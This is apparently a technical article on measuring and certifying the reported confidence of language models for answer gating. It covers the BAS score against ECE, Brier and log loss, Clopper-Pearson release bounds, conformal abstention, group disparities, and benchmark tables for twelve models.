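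On the company's test, the calibrated assistant has a BAS of 0.515, the flat one 0.432 and the inflated one 0.372. A good BAS is harder to define than a good error rate. A model that always reports zero confidence scores exactly 0, so a pass mark of 0 would admit a model that never answers. A high BAS doesn't guarantee calibration either. A model that reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.53, more than twice the 0.23 of a model that reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. This ranking makes sense for a measure of usefulness, but a developer who wants proof of calibration has to test it separately.

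### Two models that other scores cannot separate

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get eight right. Model A reports 99% confidence in every answer, and Model B reports 61%.

| Score | Model A (99%) | Model B (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Log loss | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| BAS | 0.07 | 0.42 |

Both models have a true accuracy of 80%, but Model A's confidence is 19 points too high and Model B's is 19 points too low. ECE and the Brier score give both models the same result, and AURC does not depend on the size of the gap. BAS and log loss penalise Model A much more because it gave its two wrong answers with near-certain confidence.

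Log loss and BAS can disagree too. Wu and colleagues construct two models that each answer one question correctly and one incorrectly. One model reports 99.9% confidence both times and the other 0.1%. Log loss is 3.45 for both, because it penalizes near-zero confidence in a right answer and near-certainty in a wrong one equally. These failures are very different for an answer gate, because at almost every threshold the cautious model withholds a right answer while the confident model shows a wrong one. BAS is 0.0005 for the cautious model and −2.45 for the confident one.

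In practice the difference is smaller. When Wu and colleagues tested actual models, log loss and BAS were closely correlated, because the models were overconfident far more often than underconfident. The better reason to use BAS is that it directly measures the average payoff to users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Are all thresholds equally important?

Weighting all thresholds equally is a strong assumption. Half the weight goes to thresholds below 0.5, where a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right answer gains. Only a tenth goes to thresholds above 0.9, the value that suits a hospital where one error cancels out nine right answers. This weighting helps the inflated assistant, which loses 0.70 points per question at a threshold of 0.9 but gains enough at lower thresholds to reach a respectable-looking BAS of 0.372.

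Medical statisticians had the same problem with tests that predict disease, and they use a measure called net benefit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies it to screening for opioid misuse. Net benefit is the number of patients correctly flagged, minus the number of false alarms times t/(1 − t), all divided by the total number of patients. If we count answers that are shown and right instead of patients correctly flagged, net benefit equals the payoff of the answer gate, and BAS is the area under the net benefit curve from t = 0 to t = 1.

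*Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) proposed weighting each threshold by how often people use it. The unweighted area treats all thresholds equally. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* calls this its central limitation, because a clinician may have only one threshold, and a group of clinicians will favour some over others. The opioid study used only thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50, a clinically plausible range.

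Another objection is that "uniform" depends on how the payoffs are scaled. BAS always gives 1 point for a right answer, but its penalty for an error grows with the threshold, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 points at a threshold of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. It would be equally valid to multiply the payoffs at each threshold t by (1 − t), as Terven and colleagues do, so that the gap is always 1 point. This rescaling changes the average over many thresholds without changing the decision at any single one.

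The fixed-gap scale lets us compare BAS with the older scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that practically every proper score is a weighted sum of losses at individual thresholds. Here the loss is how much worse the system does than a perfect gate, which would show every right draft and withhold every wrong one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight at threshold t as 2 for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss. The weight for BAS is 1/(1 − t).

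| Threshold | Brier score | BAS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 100 | 101 |

BAS weights strict thresholds almost as heavily as log loss does, without the extra weight that log loss puts on very lax ones. BAS equals accuracy minus its weighted losses, and it rewards knowledge through its accuracy term. The Brier score and log loss consist only of weighted losses.

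Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, think net benefit is poorly suited to averaging across thresholds, so they average losses on the fixed-gap scale instead. Their objection does not rule out BAS, because the better scale depends on why thresholds differ. If a hospital and a hobbyist value a right answer equally, but an error does more damage in the hospital, BAS has the more natural scale. If the hospital's threshold is stricter because it benefits less from right answers, the fixed-gap scale fits better. On either scale, a developer who weights thresholds uniformly is choosing whose losses count most, even if they call the weighting neutral.

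### When a few answers decide the result

In BAS, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, so a single wrong answer at exactly 100% would make the score minus infinity. Wu and colleagues prevent this by capping reported confidence at 99.99%, which limits the penalty to 8.2 points per wrong answer.

The cap can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model reports 100% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. The same test results give very different scores:

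| Highest confidence allowed | BAS |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.53 |
| 99.99% | 0.08 |
| 99.9999% | −0.38 |

A developer who used BAS in a release gate would need to fix both the cap and the pass mark before testing. Recalibration is a better remedy than a cap when there are enough questions with known answers to fit the recalibration. If it correctly maps the model's 100% confidence to 90%, BAS rises to 0.67 and the three caps no longer affect the score.

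Even with the cap at 99.99%, a few answers can change BAS substantially. If the calibrated assistant reported 100% confidence instead of 95% on just the 20 wrong drafts it had rated at 95%, its BAS would fall from 0.515 to 0.392. Nurses would notice no difference at any threshold up to 0.95, because the system was already showing them those 20 errors. The fall is a useful warning only if someone will use a threshold above 0.95.

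### Weighting BAS for a known use

Wu and colleagues also define a weighted BAS, which multiplies the payoff at each threshold by a weight w(t) before averaging. The slope of the expected score becomes w(s) × (p − s)/(1 − s), so honest reporting still gives the highest expected score as long as every weight is positive.

One study compared uniform weights with weights of 2t and 3t², which favour strict thresholds (high t). The choice of weights did not change the ranking of DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o on any of the three tests. But whether a model passes depends on its score as well as its rank. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a pass mark of 0.6 would have admitted all three models with uniform weights, two with weights of 2t, and none with weights of 3t².

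A developer who knows roughly what range of thresholds users need can set the weights to zero outside it. Flores and colleagues propose this for the Brier score and log loss, and it also works for BAS. Suppose the medical company expects hospitals to choose thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and weights that range evenly. A wrong answer then loses at most 4.5 points, so no cap is necessary. The calibrated assistant scores 0.32, the flat one 0.04 and the inflated one −0.07. The negative score means that these hospitals would be better off with no assistant than with the inflated one, which looked useful under unrestricted BAS.

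Because of the restriction, a model can report 91% or 99.99% confidence in the same answer and get the same score, since the system shows the answer at every threshold in the range either way. If a hospital later chose a threshold of 0.95, that difference would determine whether the answer was shown, but the test would not have measured it.

### One threshold or many?

For a product with one fixed answer threshold, BAS can rank the worse model higher. Models A and B above were both right 80% of the time, but Model A reported 99% confidence and Model B 61%. At a threshold of 0.75, A shows all its answers and scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.20 points per question. B shows nothing and scores 0, although its answers are accurate enough to be worth showing. Yet B has the higher BAS, 0.42 to A's 0.07.

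BAS favours B because B would do better at stricter thresholds. At 0.9, A would lose one point per question, while B would still earn 0. This protection is valuable if the threshold might rise, but otherwise the company would lose the answers that B withholds and gain nothing in return. Recalibration would remove the conflict, since it would map both 99% and 61% to 80% and give the two models the same score. The company should therefore recalibrate each model before scoring it if the product will use recalibrated confidence.

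Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit when the developer knows the threshold in advance, and the Brier score or log loss when it is uncertain. The medical assistant's threshold is known to be 0.75, so their recommendation is to use the payoff at that threshold. But the payoff should not be the only criterion, because high coverage can make up for a high error rate. The calibrated assistant scores 0.38 with a coverage of 70% and a selective error rate of 11.4%. A system that answered everything and was wrong 15.5% of the time would also score 0.38. If the company has promised hospitals an error rate of at most 12%, it should also require the model to meet that limit and a minimum coverage.

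The developer of a general model has a harder choice, because its customers have different thresholds, which it may never learn. BAS gives such a developer a single number for comparing candidates, preferably weighted to reflect the expected customers. But if this average is used as a pass mark, good results for tolerant users can offset bad results for strict ones. Kalai and colleagues instead score models separately at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The inflated assistant would fail a release gate that required a positive payoff at each threshold, because it scores 0.77, 0.54 and 0.08 points per question at the first three but −0.70 at the last.

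## How much testing does a pass mark need?

The medical company limited the selective error rate to 12%, and the assistant passed with 11.4%. But that figure comes from 80 errors in 700 answers, and the next 700 answers from the same assistant could easily contain 90 errors, or 12.9%. If a release gate only compares the observed rate with the pass mark, chance decides the close cases. An assistant with a true error rate of 13% would pass such a test almost one time in four.

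### Writing the rule

To turn "reliable enough" into something an outsider could check, the company has to fix five things before the test: a maximum selective error rate, a minimum coverage, a confidence level, a population of questions and an answer threshold. The rule might read:

> The company will release the assistant only if it passes a single test on 1,000 questions. Staff will draw these at random from the questions that nurses at the pilot hospitals asked in October. The test will use the same model version, prompt, recalibration and answer threshold (0.75) as the product. The selective error rate must be at most 12% and coverage at least 60%, each with 95% confidence.

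"With 95% confidence" means that an assistant has at most a 5% chance of passing if its true selective error rate is above 12% or its true coverage is below 60%. Requiring both checks doesn't raise that chance, because an assistant that violates one limit still has to pass the check on that limit.

The rule specifies a population because a model's error rate depends on the questions it is asked. Exam questions are easier to collect than nurses' questions, but a model that makes few errors on exam questions may make more on nurses' questions.

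The rule also requires strong evidence that the assistant's error rate is no higher than 12%. If it instead blocked release only when there was strong evidence of a higher rate, the company could make passing easier by testing fewer questions.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the assistant's true selective error rate is p and the test yields n answers. If each answer is an independent draw, the probability of seeing E errors or fewer is

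P(E or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from 0 to E and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are wrong. This probability falls as p rises. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses to certify systems that abstain, is the value of p at which it equals 5%. With any higher error rate, so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The assistant meets the limit if the bound is no higher than 12%.

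With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing an error rate under 1% therefore takes 299 answers without an error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. At 60% coverage, the company would need about 500 questions to get that many answers. If even one of the 299 were wrong, the bound would rise above 1%. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the same bound to certify 99% reliability and gives 473 as the number of trials needed to allow one failure.

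If a system makes 10 errors in 400 answers, its observed error rate is 2.5% and its upper bound is about 4.2%. It would pass with a limit of 5% but not with a limit of 4%. For the medical assistant's 80 errors in 700 answers, the bound is 13.6%, so the assistant fails the written rule. To pass, it could have made at most 69 errors, or 9.9%. Failing means only that the test cannot rule out a true error rate above 12%.

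Very small tests prove little, even when they find no failures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a check with no failures in 22 cases, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is still 13%.

The rule should also state that the bound is one-sided. For 299 flawless answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1%, while the usual two-sided 95% interval has an upper end of 1.2% because it leaves 2.5% on each side. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports separate one-sided bounds and warns readers not to mistake them for the usual interval.

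A strict test can also reject a good model. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the allowed 1%, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without an error. If the company instead collected about 1,940 answers and allowed up to 12 errors, it would have the same protection against bad models, and this good one would pass 82% of the time. As *Available Guardrails* points out, a developer who can guess the true error rate can calculate the chance of passing before running the test. For the medical company's limit of 12%, the next table gives the approximate number of questions at which the assistant would have an 80% chance of passing.

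| True selective error rate | Answers needed | Questions needed at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 170 |
| 8% | 400 | 570 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| 11.4% | 20,000 | 29,000 |

If the assistant's true rate is the observed 11.4%, the company would have to grade about 20,000 answers to have a good chance of proving that the assistant meets the limit. Improving the model would probably be a better option.

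These figures all assume that answers are independent. Nurses may ask several questions about one patient, and a model that misunderstands the case may get all of them wrong. The guarantee in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) therefore assumes that patients are independent. *Why Didn't It Check?* uses two responses to each question template and also reports results that count each template once. If 299 flawless answers came from 100 patients, and the answers about each patient were always either all right or all wrong, they would support a bound of only 3%.

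### Choosing the threshold on the test data

The bound is valid for a threshold the company fixed in advance. Suppose the company instead tries 20 thresholds on the test questions and keeps the most permissive one whose bound is below 12%. The observed error rate at each threshold depends partly on luck, and this search favors thresholds whose rates are low by chance. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low can be much higher. The thresholds share many of the same answers, which limits the increase by an amount nobody knows in advance.

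*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* includes a comparison method that searches 100 candidate thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for the search. The error rate was allowed to exceed 10% with a probability of at most 5%. On school science questions, three small models exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits of the data. The paper attributes this to the small number of calibration questions, about 590. The uncorrected search may also have contributed. So may chance variation in the test half, which can push the measured error rate above 10% even when the true rate is below it.

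Some developers may skip the bound and choose the threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) points out that this rule carries no guarantee, so the harm comes when people mistake the target for a guarantee.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* proves its exact guarantee for this split version, but the certificate it reports uses all the data for both purposes, for more statistical power. A developer can also divide the 5% by the number of thresholds (a Bonferroni correction). With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%, and the developer needs 597 answers without an error, rather than 299, to show an error rate under 1%.

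Other methods test fewer thresholds. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an algorithm for image classifiers that sorts the images by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the exact bound on the error rate there is below the target, the algorithm tries a more permissive threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. With 5,000 images this takes 13 steps, so the algorithm divides the allowed failure probability by 13 rather than by the thousands of possible thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On new photographs, the system answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

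This search relies on the error rate falling as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that the selective error rate can also rise, because a stricter threshold removes right answers as well as wrong ones. The search may then end on a threshold that misses the target. The algorithm outputs the bound for that threshold, so a developer should check it against the target.

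*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. A threshold qualifies only if the data reject that hypothesis. The developer can apply a Bonferroni correction, or put the thresholds in order before seeing the data and test them one at a time, stopping at the first failure. The second method allows each test to use the full 5%, because the developer cannot approve any bad threshold without first approving the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

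For the medical assistant, the company would start with the strictest threshold. At 0.9, 20 errors in 400 answers give a bound of 7.2%, so this threshold qualifies. At 0.75 the bound is 13.6%, so that threshold fails and testing stops. The only qualifying threshold, 0.9, has a coverage of 40%, below the required 60%, so the assistant can't pass at any threshold. If several thresholds had qualified, the company could have picked the one with the highest coverage on the same data without weakening the guarantee.

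### Conformal abstention and CIC

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed their own method, conformal abstention, for language models. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. This share can only fall as the threshold rises, which makes the statistics easier. With n calibration questions and a limit α, the method picks the most permissive threshold for which

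(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from a particular set can still produce a share of wrong answers above the limit. This share is measured over all questions, so it can be low even when the selective error rate is high. A system that answered only 20% of questions and got 40% of those wrong would have a share of 8%, the same as the medical assistant at a threshold of 0.75.

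A test of the method on Gemini Pro measured confidence by how many of ten extra responses agreed with the first. With a 10% limit on the error rate and 3,200 calibration questions about people's schedules, the system answered 8.2% of questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. When confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to its own text, the system abstained on 21.9% for a similar error rate. The test also included variants meant to keep the error rate below the limit with 95% probability. With 300 calibration questions, one variant's error rate averaged 11.4%, above the limit, so a developer should check an implementation on fresh data even if the method comes with a proof.

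A bound on graded errors also limits real errors only if the grader is reliable. On these long answers, a standard word-overlap score made 45 mistakes in 100 manual checks, so they graded with a language model instead and set its strictness so that it made four. They calculate that the measured error rate could still be up to five points too low.

CIC, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, returns to the selective error rate. Its theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and applies a Bonferroni correction. The experiments covered seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets. To measure uncertainty, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and calculated how much they differed in meaning. They split the questions in half at random 100 times, choosing the threshold on one half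 and measuring errors on the other. These are average results for four of the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the Clopper-Pearson bound:

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Error rate and coverage, 10% limit | Error rate and coverage, 5% limit | Splits with no passing threshold, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 8.8%, 99.9% | 4.0%, 62.1% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 9.0%, 93.7% | 4.2%, 71.6% | 0 |
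| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 8.6%, 51.7% | 3.8%, 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 8.6%, 56.7% | 5.7%, 29.9% | 99 |

For most models, the average error rate stayed below the limit at a useful coverage. The exception was Vicuna-7B at the 5% limit, where only one of 100 splits produced a threshold, and that threshold's error rate was above the limit. On the other question set, 14 splits produced a threshold for Vicuna-13B, with an average error rate of 5.5%. This need not contradict the theorem, which counts a split with no threshold as a success. But it shows that when a model is too weak for the limit, most of the few splits that pass can do so by luck.

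The experiments also departed from the theorem by omitting the Bonferroni correction, on the grounds that testing in a fixed order makes it unnecessary. But the published algorithm tries every confidence score in the calibration set and does not stop at the first failure, so neither the correction nor fixed-order testing protects the result. The averages in the table are encouraging, but they don't show how often individual splits exceeded the limit.

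Developers can use the same statistics with other signals of doubt. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, studied language models that misquote the Qur'an and Hadith. Their system abstains when seven model outputs disagree about a quotation, with a threshold set by a corrected Clopper-Pearson bound. It reached 94% accuracy while abstaining on 44% of the quotations. The method in Lin's *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the selective error rate only as the number of calibration questions grows without limit, so it gives no firm guarantee for a test of a few hundred questions.

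All the guarantees in this section assume that future questions resemble the test questions. Formally, they assume exchangeability, which means that the test and future questions were equally likely to arrive in any order. Hostile users break this assumption on purpose, and ordinary differences between hospitals can break it too. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* measures the effect by splitting the same data twice, once at random and once by group. The medical company could do the same by choosing the threshold on questions from some hospitals and testing it on questions from others. If the error rate is much higher than with a random split, results on the October questions are a poor guide to results at a new hospital.

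### Testing until something passes

A developer rarely tests only one model. Suppose it has five candidates, each with a true error rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If one does, the developer would release a model that passed by luck, and its report would look the same as the report on a model that passed on merit. The same calculation applies if the developer tests one candidate five times on fresh questions.

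Reusing the same questions for each candidate makes a lucky pass less likely than 23%, because similar candidates would tend to pass or fail together. But the developer could also learn which questions the candidates failed and fix the model's answers to only those.

The company could allow each candidate a 1% chance of a false pass instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of at least one false pass among five candidates below 5%. Showing an error rate under 1% would then take 459 flawless answers per candidate instead of 299. The company also has to count every attempt, including failed versions that it retested with a slightly different prompt.

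Checking the results as they come in is a subtler form of retesting. If staff calculate the bound after every 100 answers and stop when it drops below 12%, they give the assistant many chances to pass. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), a paper on release gates for models, warns that a bound for a fixed sample isn't valid if someone rechecks it as data accumulate. It adds that a guarantee about the models that pass the gate doesn't extend to one that the developer later picks from them by another rule.

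A developer can make these problems visible by committing to a test plan in advance. For its prospective experiments, *Why Didn't It Check?* fixed the requests, the scoring rules and a limit of one attempt before collecting any data, and kept the raw records. If a developer did the same for a release test, auditors could see how many attempts it had made.

### Which groups get the wrong answers?

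An overall error rate can hide a dangerously high rate for one group of questions. Suppose that 50 of the assistant's 600 answers about adults are wrong, and 30 of its 100 answers about children. The overall error rate is still 11.4% (80 of 700), but the rate for questions about children is 30%.

Raising the threshold may not help the group that needs it most. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested image and text classifiers on five datasets where models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. For instance, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

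On all five datasets, abstention raised average accuracy but favoured the groups that were already doing well. In a task on judging whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task on hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system abstained more, because its most confident answers there were more likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention. Abstention then helped every group, but this training requires data labelled by group.

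A newer paper, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found a related problem when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. A single threshold chosen on one mix exceeded the 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials on another. The paper's method, HG-CRC, sets a separate threshold for each group, with a Bonferroni correction across groups. On the science questions, two of the three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage for one of them, Qwen3-4B, fell from 85% to 48%. On a harder set of questions, one of these two models abstained on everything and the other still exceeded the limit in its worst group.

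Separate limits also require much more testing. If the true error rate for children is 8%, the company needs about 400 answers about children for an 80% chance of meeting the 12% limit. One answer in seven concerns children, so the company needs about 2,800 answers in total, unless staff deliberately collect more questions about children. Very small groups may be impossible to certify. HG-CRC ignores any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions, and even 30 flawless answers only just bring the upper bound below 10%. Correcting for five groups raises the number of flawless answers needed to 44.

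Each group also needs its own minimum coverage, or the assistant could meet the limit for children by hardly ever answering questions about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

### When a higher threshold stops helping

If the assistant narrowly fails, the obvious response is to raise its answer threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows when this is safe. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of confidence where answers are more accurate, on average, than those given with higher confidence. A developer can look for them by sorting held-out answers into confidence bands and comparing each band's accuracy with that of all higher-confidence answers. The medical assistant has none, since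 its accuracy rises with each band, from 30% to 60%, 80% and 95%.

Doku applied the check to several systems, though not to language models. In one that assigned 10,000 hospital patients to care pathways, accuracy rose steadily over five bands, from 23% to 94%. Error did not fall steadily in a system that predicted film ratings when Doku trained it on older ratings and tested it on newer ones. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035.

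The film system's confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had for a viewer and a film. That count shows where data are missing, but not where tastes have changed. When Doku instead measured confidence by the agreement among five models, the error fell almost steadily, from 1.024 to 1.001. A medical assistant's confidence could fail in the same way as the rating count after a change in dosing guidelines. The assistant might be most confident about the old dose because many documents repeat it. A higher threshold would then let the outdated answer through while blocking correct answers about rarer drugs.

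### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system tested, so a new model version needs a new test. Even if the new version is more accurate on average, its confidence may relate differently to its errors. The guarantee for CIC explicitly assumes that the model and the way it generates answers stay fixed. If the medical company rents its model from another firm, an update by that firm also requires a new test.

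A new prompt also requires a retest, even if the model is the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* found that after a change in prompt format, the thresholds had to be recalibrated to restore the guarantees. The method held up better under quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. But the tests covered only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so this result doesn't justify skipping the test for a larger quantized model. A developer also can't assume that an old recalibration still works, since one fitted on one dataset can fail on another.

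Changing the threshold normally requires a new test as well. But if a company used Angelopoulos and colleagues' method to approve several thresholds at once, the guarantee covers all of them together. The company could then offer hospitals a choice among them, or switch between them later, without grading any new answers.

The error rate can also change even if the company changes nothing. Suppose a children's hospital adopts the assistant and half of all answers now concern children. With the error rates from the earlier example, 8.3% for adults and 30% for children, the overall rate would be 19%. The company would notice only if it kept grading a random sample of answers after release. These checks are also repeated tests. If the company plans four a year and wants at most a 5% chance of any false pass among them, it should allow 1.25% for each.

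## How far can a model's reported confidence be trusted?

Release tests rely on reported confidence because outsiders often have no other measure of a model's confidence. A hospital or auditor using a model through its developer's online service usually receives only text, not the probabilities the model computed for each word. But anyone who can send a prompt can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, and can ask competing models in the same way. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose text-only questioning for this reason in *ConfidenceBench*. They also warn that because the model writes the number, it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's habits in following instructions.

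### Four ways of asking

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of getting a number out of a model:

- Direct: the model gives a short answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same reply.
- Self-reflection: the model answers first. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks for the probability that the answer is correct.
- Top-k: the model lists its k most likely answers (three in these tests) with probabilities that add up to 1. The tester takes the most probable answer and its probability.
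- Top-k with self-reflection: the model lists the candidates first and assigns the probabilities in a second step.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) argues that asking for a single confidence number lets a model focus on the answer it already rates most likely. Suppose a nurse asks the medical assistant for a dose. If asked directly, it might reply "5 mg" with 95% confidence. If asked for three candidates, it must also list 10 mg and 2.5 mg, and any probability it gives them leaves less for 5 mg.

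### Twelve models on three sets of questions

Wu and colleagues used the direct method with twelve models on SimpleQA's short factual questions, MedQA's medical exam questions, and the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A system that never answers would have a BAS of 0.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | BAS | MedQA: right | BAS | AIME: right | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
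| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | −0.63 | 91.8% | 0.76 | 65.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.70 | 11.7% | −5.06 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.74 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | −0.90 | 91.0% | 0.73 | 55.0% | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | −1.09 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 43.3% | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | 86.9% | 0.68 | 85.0% | 0.48 |
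| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 8.3% | −3.81 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 84.8% | 0.57 | 30.0% | −1.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 79.8% | 0.48 | 11.7% | −5.01 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | −1.63 | 80.0% | 0.47 | 5.0% | −1.68 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 15.0% | −6.52 |

On SimpleQA, every model scored below zero, so users whose confidence thresholds were evenly spread would have done better with a system that never answered. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points. On MedQA, every model scored above zero, and the gap ranged from 3 to 14 points.

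The models differed most on AIME. GPT-4o got more problems right than Mistral Small, but its BAS was far lower, at −5.06. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy would get that score if it reported about 99.9% confidence in every wrong answer. But AIME is a small test, and the margin of error on that score is about one point.

Larger and more accurate models tended to have better BAS, but there were many exceptions. GPT-oss-120b answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than Llama 3.3 but was penalized far less for overconfidence. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy, ECE and AURC on SimpleQA, yet Llama's BAS was 1.7 points lower because it reported close to 100% confidence in more of its wrong answers.

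Wu and colleagues then repeated SimpleQA with five of the models, changing only the way of asking. The figures are BAS:

| Model | Direct | Self-reflection | Top-k | Top-k with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
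| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Top-k was best for all five models. It raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to −0.25, but accuracy and AURC hardly changed. Llama's reported confidence was lower, but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer could get most of this gain by rewriting one prompt.

Top-k confidence also can't fall below a third, because it is the largest of three probabilities that add up to 1. That minimum is too high for these five models, none of which answered even a fifth of the questions correctly. A model therefore can't report very low confidence, even when its answer is a guess. One remedy is to include "None of the above" among the candidates, as *Probability is Not Enough* does for open-ended questions.

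### What recalibration repairs

A developer can also recalibrate the model's reported confidence afterwards, without changing the prompt. Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may be flat in places but never falls, so it can't rank a less confident answer above a more confident one. They fitted the curve on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000.

Llama's ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But how well does the corrected confidence predict whether any single answer is right?

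A simple comparison helps. Suppose a model has accuracy a and reports exactly a on every question. Each right answer scores a and each wrong one scores a + ln(1 − a), so its BAS is

a × a + (1 − a) × [a + ln(1 − a)] = a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

For Llama's accuracy of 19.4%, this is 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806, or about 0.020. Such a model is calibrated but useless to an answer gate, like the flat version of the medical assistant. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies in Wu and colleagues' main benchmark; they do not make this comparison themselves.

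| Model | BAS before recalibration | BAS after | BAS with the same confidence in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

None of the five models clearly beats the constant report. Llama's lead of 0.004 is smaller than its margin of error, 0.007. If Llama had reported full confidence in every right answer and none in every wrong one, it would have scored about 0.194. The comparison is rougher for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss-120b because their accuracy on these questions may have been lower than in the main benchmark. Their ECE before recalibration was four to six points higher than it was there.

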